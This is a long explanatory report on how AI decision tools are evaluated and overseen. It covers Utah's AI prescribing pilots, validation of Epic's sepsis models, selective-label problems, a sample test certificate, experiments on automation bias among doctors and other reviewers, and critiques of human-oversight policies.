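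To move to the pilot's next stage, however, the company needs only 95% agreement with physicians, along with no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. If the state judged agreement on 100 cases and physicians disagreed with the software on five, the long-run disagreement rate could be as high as 10%. Software with a long-run disagreement rate of 7% would still meet the 95% target in about three out of ten batches of 100 cases.

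Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of its recommendations, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The target is therefore slightly lower than the rate the company claims. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set a stricter target for Legion Health, whose software renews existing psychiatric prescriptions. Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. If it passed the second test with nine disagreements, the maximum allowed, the upper limit on its disagreement rate would be about 1.6%. A looser target for acne creams is defensible because a mistake usually does less harm, but meeting it wouldn't show that mistakes are rare.

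The software must also have missed no "hard stops", rules that prevent it from treating certain people, such as pregnant patients and those with severe acne. The strength of this evidence depends on how many such patients apply. If the first 100 applicants included ten and the software stopped all ten, it could still miss as many as 26% of such patients in the long run.

Agreement is also an imperfect ground truth. Physicians who are asked to approve a prescription have already seen the AI's answer, so automation bias could raise the agreement rate. The state could reduce this bias by having them write their own prescription first. Physicians might also agree with a treatment that doesn't work. Acne treatments often take two or three months to have their full effect, while the first two stages can be as short as four and eight weeks.

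In the third stage, the software must issue about 2,990 prescriptions before physicians have reviewed a random sample of 299. Physicians will also review every case that involves a side effect or is escalated to a human. This is a good way to find problems, but the state shouldn't mix those cases with the random sample when it estimates an error rate.

Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested "10,000 plus cases" before the pilot (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). That many cases could support a much tighter limit on the error rate than the pilot's first stages can, but only if the cases resemble the patients who now use the app and someone judged them independently.

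### Outcomes that nobody sees

An agency that investigates only flagged claims learns which flags were wrong, but not which unflagged claims were wrongly paid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

Lenders have a harder problem, because they don't find out whether the applicants they refused would have repaid. Suppose a bank lends to 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of those borrowers default. If 10% of the 300 it refused would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants is 6.5%, but if 40% would have, it is 15.5%. More data on the 700 borrowers can't show which figure is right, so the bank can't tell how often its system labels a good applicant a bad risk. It could estimate this by lending to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse, though it would lose money on some of them.

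A benefits agency can investigate a random sample of unflagged claims instead, but the sample may need to be large. In the example with a million claims, the system left 933,000 unflagged, and 2,000 of those were wrongly paid, or about 1 in 470. A random sample of 300 would contain no wrongly paid claims more than half the time. That result could lead the agency to conclude that the system misses almost nothing, even though it would also be consistent with an error rate of 1% among unflagged claims. At that rate, the system would miss about 9,300 wrongly paid claims, and its sensitivity would be 66%, not 90%.

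### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

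In 2021 a team at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays there. The AUROC was only 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In outside tests, the first version's AUROC has ranged from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

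Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest reasons for the gap between Epic's tests and the outside ones. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, but doctors often prescribe these because they already suspect an infection, so a model can score well without giving them new information. Epic had also tested the model against labels that weren't based on clinical criteria, and the model did not transfer well between hospitals.

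In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems. For each system, they found the score at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases, then measured its precision.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
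| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version is a real improvement on the old one, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and precision of 7% to 14% on the same patients. Epic's own tests of the new version gave AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time outside tests broadly confirmed the developer's figures. But most alerts are still false alarms, and a hospital can't safely use another's alert threshold. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer among its patients.

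By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Some of those still using the first version may have found that it works tolerably on their own patients. Any that have not tested it locally are relying on a model that did badly in several published tests.

### How the count changes the result

On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues ignored the new version's scores in a patient's first hour if a blood count was not yet available. They therefore had to exclude patients who met the sepsis criteria during that time, who made up 30% of sepsis patients at Michigan. Catching 60% of the remaining patients there means warning doctors about only 42% of all sepsis cases. Some of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors needed no prediction, but a hospital that saw only the 60% figure would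 expect more warnings than it got.

The result also depends on whether the tester counts patients or predictions. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes, and the typical Michigan patient received 93. Of the patients it flagged, 13% developed sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 2% of scores above the threshold came within the four hours before sepsis. The 13% figure helps estimate how many patients doctors will examine unnecessarily. The 2% figure is closer to what a nurse experiences if every high score sets off an alert, although a hospital can silence repeats.

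The definition of sepsis matters too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the new version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. They scored the same predictions against three established definitions:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
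| SEP-1 | Reporting hospital quality | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health monitoring | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model had its best AUROC with the SEP-1 definition of sepsis, but its best precision with Sepsis-3, under which more than twice as many visits count as sepsis. A salesperson could therefore choose the definition that made the model look better on either measure and still report a true figure.

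All three definitions are proxies for the illness. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, counts an infection as suspected only if doctors ordered a laboratory culture and gave antibiotics. Doctors at their four health systems received the new model's alerts, and an alert could have prompted a doctor to do both, which might have made a false alarm look correct. An alert could also have led to early treatment that prevented organ damage, making a correct warning look like a false alarm. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, so there is no sign of a large net effect, but the two effects could have partly cancelled out.

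Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by running the model silently, so that doctors never saw its scores. They also checked whether the scores merely reflected what doctors had already done. When they kept only the scores from before a doctor first ordered a lactate test, often a sign of suspected sepsis, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used orders for blood cultures or antibiotics as the cut-off. The model may therefore give useful early warnings, but probably less reliably than the overall AUROC suggests. A silent test also can't show whether the alerts help patients.

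### Subgroups and change over time

A high average can hide poor results for the patients whose predictions matter most. About two-thirds of the visits in Dutta and colleagues' test were by emergency patients who went home without being admitted, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Telling these patients from seriously ill ones is fairly easy, which raises the overall AUROC. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom doctors most need help, the AUROC under Sepsis-3 was 0.75, well below the overall 0.89. The AUROC varied much less by race, from 0.88 for white patients to 0.92 for Black patients, so a hospital that compared only demographic groups would have missed the larger gap.

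A test also needs enough cases in each group. Doctronic, another company in Utah's programme, uses AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines. Its original agreement allowed it to move to lighter supervision after filling 250 prescriptions in total. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed this to 250 for each group of medicines. Under the original rule, 250 prescriptions without an error could have included only 25 for some group, which would leave an error rate of up to 11% plausible for those medicines.

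Error rates can change after a test because the population changes or because people adapt to the system. The ICO recommends that organisations decide in advance how much deterioration should trigger retraining. If the skills a job requires change every two years, for example, an employer should expect to retrain its CV-scoring software at least that often. Dutta and colleagues found no deterioration over five and a half months, but that period was too short to include a full year of seasonal illness, and nobody changed the model during it.

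### Right once and right every time

In most tests, a system answers each question once. This works for a simple scoring formula, which gives the same answer whenever it receives the same data. But many AI models can answer differently when someone runs the same request again or changes a few words.

Kelly and colleagues arranged their 544 questions in sets of four close variants and ran each question six times. From the results they calculated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each variant four times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they would get all 16 right on only 86% of sets. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, would do so on 92%.

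If each answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get 16 in a row only 61% of the time. The leading models did much better because their mistakes clustered on particular questions. Across the 18 models tested, about half the shortfall from a perfect score came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half from questions that it got right on only some tries.

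If a model always misreads a certain form, staff can find the fault and route those forms to a person. If it misreads the form only occasionally, a single test may miss the problem, and an official who reruns a disputed case may get the right answer and wrongly conclude that there was no mistake. Small changes to a case can matter as much as reruns. Among the top 12 models, most sets of four nearly identical variants that had any mistakes had them on just one variant, so passing one version of a case didn't guarantee passing another.

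These percentages don't estimate error rates for office work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed. People also got about 9% of the original questions wrong, and nobody tested their consistency over 16 attempts. Still, any organisation that depends on consistency should measure it directly, especially if its software reads images, because about 73% of the models' wrong answers were errors of visual perception.

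### Tests of the wrong thing

A careful sample and a narrow interval don't make a test valid if it measures the wrong thing. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022), Coston and colleagues address this problem by drawing on the theory that social scientists use to judge whether, say, an intelligence test measures intelligence. They turn that theory into questions about whether the prediction task is legitimate and whether the data suit it, for an organisation to answer and document before it relies on a predictive tool.

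A hospital could ask, for example, whether a sepsis model predicts the illness or the doctor's response to it. A bank could ask whether the people it has lent to resemble the people it has always refused. An organisation can answer such questions cheaply, before it pays for a large test. But the answers depend on judgment, and an organisation that has already bought a tool has a reason to judge it favourably.

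Raji and colleagues argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) that people debating AI policy often assume the systems work and ask only whether their use is fair or ethical, even though many systems in use don't do what their makers claim. They divide the failures into impossible tasks, engineering mistakes, breakdowns after deployment, and false or exaggerated claims about what a product can do.

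Software could score highly on a test of an impossible task, such as detecting criminality from a face. If all the criminals' pictures were police mugshots and all the others came from company websites, the software would only need to tell the two kinds of photograph apart. A tester could expose this by photographing everyone the same way.

Comparing a system with a trivial rule, such as never flagging anything, helps to catch more ordinary failures. If a vendor's product does no better than such a rule when errors are weighted by the harm they do, the agency would be better off without it. Raji and colleagues' examples show that an agency shouldn't assume that a system performs its basic function, but we can't infer from them what share of all systems fail, because failures attract more attention than software that works.

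### What an honest certificate would state

Permission to operate is different from a certificate, which formally states that a system has been tested and meets a stated standard. For example, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) allows Nolla to run its pilot but specifies that this is not an endorsement of the company's use of AI.

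Here is what a useful certificate might contain for an invented benefits system, based on the test of 5,000 claims described above:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Claims checker 3.2, flagging scores of 70 or more |
| Permitted use | Choosing claims for an officer to examine, not stopping payments |
| Tester | An independent laboratory, paid by the agency |
| Population | 5,000 claims drawn at random from those this agency received between January and June 2026 |
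| Ground truth | Full investigation by officers who had not seen the scores |
| Missed cases | 10 of 100 wrongly paid claims: 10% (95% interval 6% to 17%) |
| Wrong flags | 245 of 4,900 correct claims: 5% (4.4% to 5.6%) |
| Precision | 90 of 335 flags: 27% (22% to 32%) |
| Wrong flags by group | Irregular earnings, 60 of 400: 15% (12% to 19%). Other claimants, 185 of 4,500: 4% |
| Unreadable files | 12, counted as not flagged |
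| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or any earlier change to the software, claim form or benefit rules |

The version matters because an update can change the error rates. In *Challenging the Machine*, a report on how people can contest automated government decisions, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) recommend testing with real-world examples before deployment and again after any non-trivial change. They also want agencies to keep old versions and full records so that they can reproduce a challenged decision. An expiry date covers gradual changes that happen without an update. The right interval depends on how fast the population changes and how much harm an unnoticed fault could do.

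The breakdown by group could change what the agency does. Suppose that 9 of the 90 correct flags were for people with irregular earnings. Precision in that group would be 9 out of 69, or 13%, compared with 81 out of 266, or 30%, for everyone else. If the agency required at least 20% precision to open an examination, it could justify acting on flags for other claimants but not for people with irregular earnings, even though the overall precision of 27% is above the threshold.

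## Controlled experiments on following wrong advice

A certificate can give a system's error rate, but not how often its users will follow wrong advice. Psychologists and computer scientists measure this in experiments where they know the right answers and control or record when the advice is wrong.

### The standard design

Researchers give people a set of cases to decide, such as medical scans, along with a computer's advice on each. Some of the advice is wrong, usually because the researchers planted the errors. They compare these people's decisions with those of people who had correct advice or none. If they assigned people at random to large enough groups, the advice is the most likely explanation for any difference.

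The measured effect of wrong advice depends heavily on the comparison group. Suppose that 60% of people get a case right with no advice, 80% with correct advice and 45% with wrong advice. The gap between correct and wrong advice is 35 points, but 20 of those points come from correct advice helping people and only 15 from wrong advice harming them. An experiment without a no-advice group can't separate the two effects.

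Experiments that record participants' own answers before showing them the advice may make participants more independent than they would be at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites evidence that people rely on AI more if they see its recommendation before forming their own view. An office where staff see the score first, at the top of the file, should therefore expect more deference than these experiments find.

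### Flight simulators and the first reviews

In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published an experiment in which people performed a simulated flight task, some with a computerised monitor that was very reliable but not perfect, and others without one. The group without the monitor did better at watching for events. People who had the monitor missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its wrong instructions even when these contradicted their training and other instruments that were working properly.

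*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes Skitka and colleagues attributing this to people saving effort. *Check the box!* describes a later flight simulation in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone.

In 2012 Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 studies from healthcare, aviation and human-computer interaction. They combined results from the clinical studies and found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, according to a summary by the blog Ethical Psychology (2026). The increase is relative, so if doctors would get 20 of 100 such cases wrong on their own, wrong advice would raise that to about 25.

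The software in those studies was mostly much simpler than today's. A chatbot can support a wrong diagnosis with a fluent, confident argument, which might make doctors more likely to accept it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls this concern plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

### The Lahore trial

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on a summer 2025 trial of 44 doctors, sponsored by Lahore University of Management Sciences. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

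Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from short written accounts, called vignettes. They could consult their usual references and recommendations from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. The trial's registration, in MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

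Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They judged the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. They also recorded whether the doctor's first choice of diagnosis was right.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six | Adjusted gap (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
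| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

These averages probably understate how much an error lowered scores on the case it appeared in, because the second group received correct advice on three of its six vignettes. If doctors in that group did as well on those three as the other group did overall, they scored only about 62% on the three with errors. The averages also include doctors who never saw the errors, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

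The trial compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show that the doctors would have done better with no advice. Another trial in Pakistan suggests that they might have done worse. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among 58 doctors with similar training, those who could consult a language model scored 71.4% and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%. The two trials may have used vignettes of different difficulty, so their scores aren't directly comparable. But if unaided doctors would have scored near 43% in the Lahore trial, even the group with faulty advice did better than it would have with none.

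In that second trial the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it, so they must have rejected or overlooked some of its good answers. Doctors with this kind of training can therefore rely on a model too little as well as too much. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tests whether a behavioural nudge helps doctors match their scrutiny to the quality of the advice.

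### Mammograms and tumour cells

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

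| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. The wrong suggestions may not have caused all of these mistakes, since the radiologists also misrated about a fifth of the images when the suggestion was right. Like the Lahore trial, the experiment compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it can't show how they would have rated the same images without advice.

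Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, did collect unaided answers. They asked 28 pathology professionals to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a real system that made its own mistakes and was highly accurate on about half the images. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the level that one type of genetic test requires.

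In this study, switching to the AI's answer did slightly more harm than good, with 38 changes for the worse and 29 for the better. Yet the estimates became more accurate on average. The typical error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second countdown. An estimate can move closer to the truth and still cross the 25% line in the wrong direction. For example, if the true figure is 24%, moving from 15% to 26% reduces the error but makes a right answer wrong.

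Rosbach and colleagues put the rate of automation bias at 7% (38 of the 560 assessments made with the AI). They note that earlier medical studies in Goddard's review found rates of 6% to 11%. But many of the 560 assessments could not have produced this error, because the AI was right or the participant had been wrong from the start. Among assessments where the participant was right at first and the AI was wrong, the rate must have been higher than 7%.

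However, some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. Judging tumour cells by eye is imprecise, and a pathologist who says 23% one week could easily say 27% two weeks later. A control group that made both estimates without the AI would have shown how often this happens.

The evidence that the AI's answers influenced people's estimates is stronger. On average, participants' second estimates were about halfway between their first estimate and the AI's. They moved towards the AI's estimate even when it was inaccurate, though less far. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the countdown made them move further towards the AI's estimates.

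### Checking an AI's figures

Many office jobs now involve checking data that software has extracted from documents. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of checking with 2,784 people recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure that the researchers had written but presented as extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers scored people on the last seven tables, where four figures were wrong and three were right.

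People got about two-thirds of these right. Accepting every figure would have scored 43% and rejecting every figure 57%, so they did add something, but how much depended on the type of error:

| Error in the AI's figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| Mistyped or invented number | 82% |
| Right table, wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Broke the rules for what counts as an emission figure | 31% |

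People could spot the first two types by comparing the figure with the table, but to catch the third they had to understand the accounting rules. For one table, the AI's figure was correct but people needed specialist knowledge to see why, and only 21% accepted it. Paying closer attention probably wouldn't have been enough to prevent these mistakes. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experimental studies in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and also point to the difficulty of checking as a cause of automation bias. They add that the software's explanations often don't help, and that those that are too technical or too simple can increase misplaced trust, especially among inexperienced staff.

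Beck and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the task. Half the participants had to supply the correct number whenever they rejected a figure. These participants rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse. Starting with three wrong figures instead of three right ones made no clear difference to how people treated the rest. The chance of a £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants also made no clear difference, though the bonus may have been too small to matter.

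Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better, based on a survey that 1,230 of them had completed a week earlier. Those who were sceptical of AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. This was only a correlation, because researchers cannot randomly assign attitudes.

The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many mistakes the AI caused. Someone who doesn't know the accounting rules might have picked the same wrong figure from the table unaided, which would not be automation bias.

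### Experiments that found little or no automation bias

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions that public officials might make. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance, which conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The 605 participants in the first experiment were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second experiment, with 904 people, and the third, with 1,345 civil servants, had the same result.

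This is evidence against people giving machines special authority, but not against over-reliance in general, because people could follow an algorithm and an expert equally often and still follow both too much. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, regardless of its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. An agency that looked only at how often its staff followed advice overall would miss this difference.

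The civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm in childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. If so, officials elsewhere, or the same officials a few years later, might behave differently.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from nine countries who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy, using the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

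The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, in which all the distinguishing features were at least partly visible. Kahn and colleagues coded each response in one of four ways:

| | AI was wrong | AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| **Person switched to the AI's answer** | Automation bias | Correct use |
| **Person did not switch** | Correct rejection | Algorithm aversion |

By this count, automation bias occurred in 9.0% of the public's rounds and 3.9% of the cadets', while algorithm aversion occurred in 45.1% and 44.4%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

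The percentages don't support that conclusion, because they seem to include rounds in which the person and the AI agreed. If a cadet correctly identified a friendly aircraft, the AI agreed, and the cadet kept the answer, that round would count as algorithm aversion because the AI was right and the cadet didn't switch. Kahn and colleagues write that they kept only rounds in which the advice contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals suggest otherwise. The 702 members of the public had five easy rounds each, about 45% of them with AI advice, which makes roughly 1,580 rounds with AI advice. The published total is 1,592, about what it would be if rounds with agreement had been kept. The true rate of aversion could be far below 45%.

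The figures for automation bias are too low for a similar reason. They are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the public followed it 18.2% of the time and the cadets 8.3%. Even these rates include people whose first answer was wrong and who therefore had no correct answer to abandon.

The cadets still followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but it isn't clear why. They may have benefited from their military and AI training, as Kahn and colleagues suggest. They also took the test in 2025, three years after the public did, and were better at the task. They got 77% right in the practice rounds, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give. Someone who is guessing loses nothing on average by switching to the AI's answer, even if the AI is also guessing. The difference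 between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a rough measure of skill.

The cadets also paid more attention to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. They switched nearly twice as often when told that the AI or analyst had undergone extensive testing as when told that testing was still under way. The young members of the public switched about equally often in both cases. Neither group clearly distinguished between AI and human advice, which agrees with the Dutch experiments.

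### Do experts do better on realistic tasks?

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that experiments may disagree because their participants and tasks differ. In their survey of research on AI explanations, they count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Of the studies that found bias, five used crowd workers, who are paid for small online jobs, on tasks unrelated to their lives, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used experts on tasks outside their normal work, and three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker bias. These add up to ten, not nine, so at least one count is wrong. All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks.

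One proposed explanation is that crowd workers follow wrong advice because they want to finish quickly and have no stake in the answer. This is plausible, but experts also differ from crowd workers in what they know, and an expert who recognises a mistake doesn't need a special incentive to reject it. Most of the studies that found bias also asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking a fact. There are too few studies to tell which of these differences matters most.

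The medical experiments also limit how much this pattern can reassure an organisation. Radiologists rating mammograms and pathologists estimating tumour cells are experts doing something close to their normal work, and wrong advice still pulled them towards wrong answers. The mammogram results by experience suggest that expertise reduces automation bias without removing it. A caseworker who joined last month lacks that expertise, even if they have the same job title as a veteran.

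### From the experiment to daily work

These experiments are good at showing that advice changes decisions, because the researchers know the right answers and often control who sees what. They are much less informative about how many wrong decisions an organisation will make. One reason is that the advice in them is wrong so often:

| Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
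| Diagnosing vignettes | 3 of 6 | Doctors with error-free advice |
| Rating mammograms | 12 of 40, after 10 correct | The same radiologists when advice was right |
| Estimating tumour cells | Substantial errors on about half | The same people without advice |
| Checking emissions figures | 4 of 7 | No group without advice |
| Identifying aircraft | About half | The same people's first answers |

Researchers use high error rates because, if only 1% of the advice were wrong, a participant would have to judge 10,000 cases to encounter 100 errors. Some workplaces have error rates this high, such as hospitals where most sepsis alerts are false alarms. But a system that reads forms or renews prescriptions might be wrong in 1% of cases or fewer.

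People may be worse at catching errors when they are rare. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Suppose that half of the advice in an experiment is wrong, and people follow half of that wrong advice. They make 25 bad decisions per 100 cases as a result. If 1% of the advice in an office is wrong and staff follow 90% of that wrong advice, they make only 0.9 such decisions per 100 cases, although they catch a much smaller share of the errors. Over 500,000 cases a year, that is still 4,500 bad decisions.

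The error rate can also change who seems to be a good reviewer. A sceptic might catch 80% of wrong figures but reject 30% of correct ones, while a more trusting colleague catches 60% and rejects 15%. On the seven tables Beck and colleagues used, the sceptic would average 76% accuracy and the colleague 71%. If only 5% of figures were wrong, the sceptic's accuracy would be about 71% and the colleague's 84%. In every 100 figures, the sceptic would catch one more error but wrongly reject about 14 more correct figures. An organisation that hired sceptics because of the experiment could therefore end up with less accurate work, though this might be worthwhile if a missed error did enough harm.

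Workload also matters. Most of these participants had one task and a short list of cases, whereas a caseworker may have a full queue and calls to answer. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier experiments, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention. The people checking emissions figures spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the other seven. Practice probably explains some of the drop, but the test was too short to show how carefully they would check the thousandth table.

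Unlike participants, staff at work can also ask a colleague, phone the claimant or order another test. They may learn which mistakes their software tends to make, and they know that a real person will bear the consequences. But *Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the mistaken automated diagnoses of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. In 10% of the cases this led to unnecessary drug treatment.

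Most of the recent experiments also test only commission errors. The cadets, for example, couldn't revise their answer in rounds without advice, so Kahn and colleagues couldn't measure what people miss when a system gives no advice. An organisation could measure both kinds of error by mixing cases with known answers into its staff's normal work, including some that the software had wrongly flagged and some that it had wrongly passed. It would need to plant them at a realistic rate for months to find out how its staff treat rare mistakes.

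## Trials of human review and of ways to improve it

Trials with planted errors measure how often people follow bad advice. But an organisation deciding whether to pay for a reviewer needs to compare the mistakes its system makes alone with the mistakes left after a person has checked it. Many laws, including the EU's AI Act, require human oversight on the assumption that the check helps.

### Green's case against human oversight

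*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, and others require that officials be free to depart from its recommendations. The most demanding ones call for "meaningful" oversight, in which the reviewer can override the system, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant evidence.

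Green argues that people have not shown they can reliably do what policies on human review ask of them. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions by hiring someone to approve everything. Letting people override a system helps only if they override it in the right cases, and in most of the experiments Green cites they did not. London police officers who checked matches from live facial recognition judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often departed from risk scores, but mainly to detain people whose scores favoured release. They were also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations meant to help reviewers understand a system sometimes made people trust its wrong answers more.

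Green also thinks these policies do harm. A promised human check makes a flawed system look safe enough to buy, and when the system fails, the blame falls on a junior employee instead of the managers who chose it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

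Green would instead require an agency to justify each system in writing, with evidence that its proposed human review works, and to get public approval before using the system. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), takes a similar view of human review. It adds that staff may be afraid to override a system in case it later proves right. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

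### What can be said in reply

Green mentions one counter-example, an evaluation in which child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their screening tool's errors. So reviewers don't always fail, but one success is weak evidence for the 41 policies on human oversight.

The evidence about judges also depends on what counts as a mistake. A judge who detains someone the tool would release may be worse than the tool at predicting crime, or may be more concerned about preventing a new crime than the tool's designers were. That greater concern doesn't explain why judges would treat Black and white defendants with the same score differently.

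Green says that if people often need to override an algorithm, the agency should improve it or stop using it. This is too strict for systems that only choose which cases to examine, because an officer who opens a flagged file and asks for payslips collects evidence the system didn't have. Most of Green's evidence concerns people deciding on the spot whether a prediction is right, which is harder. These objections don't weaken the demand that an agency test its reviewers before relying on them.

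### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. All the experiments measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of 5 points.

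| Person and AI together, compared with | g (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) |
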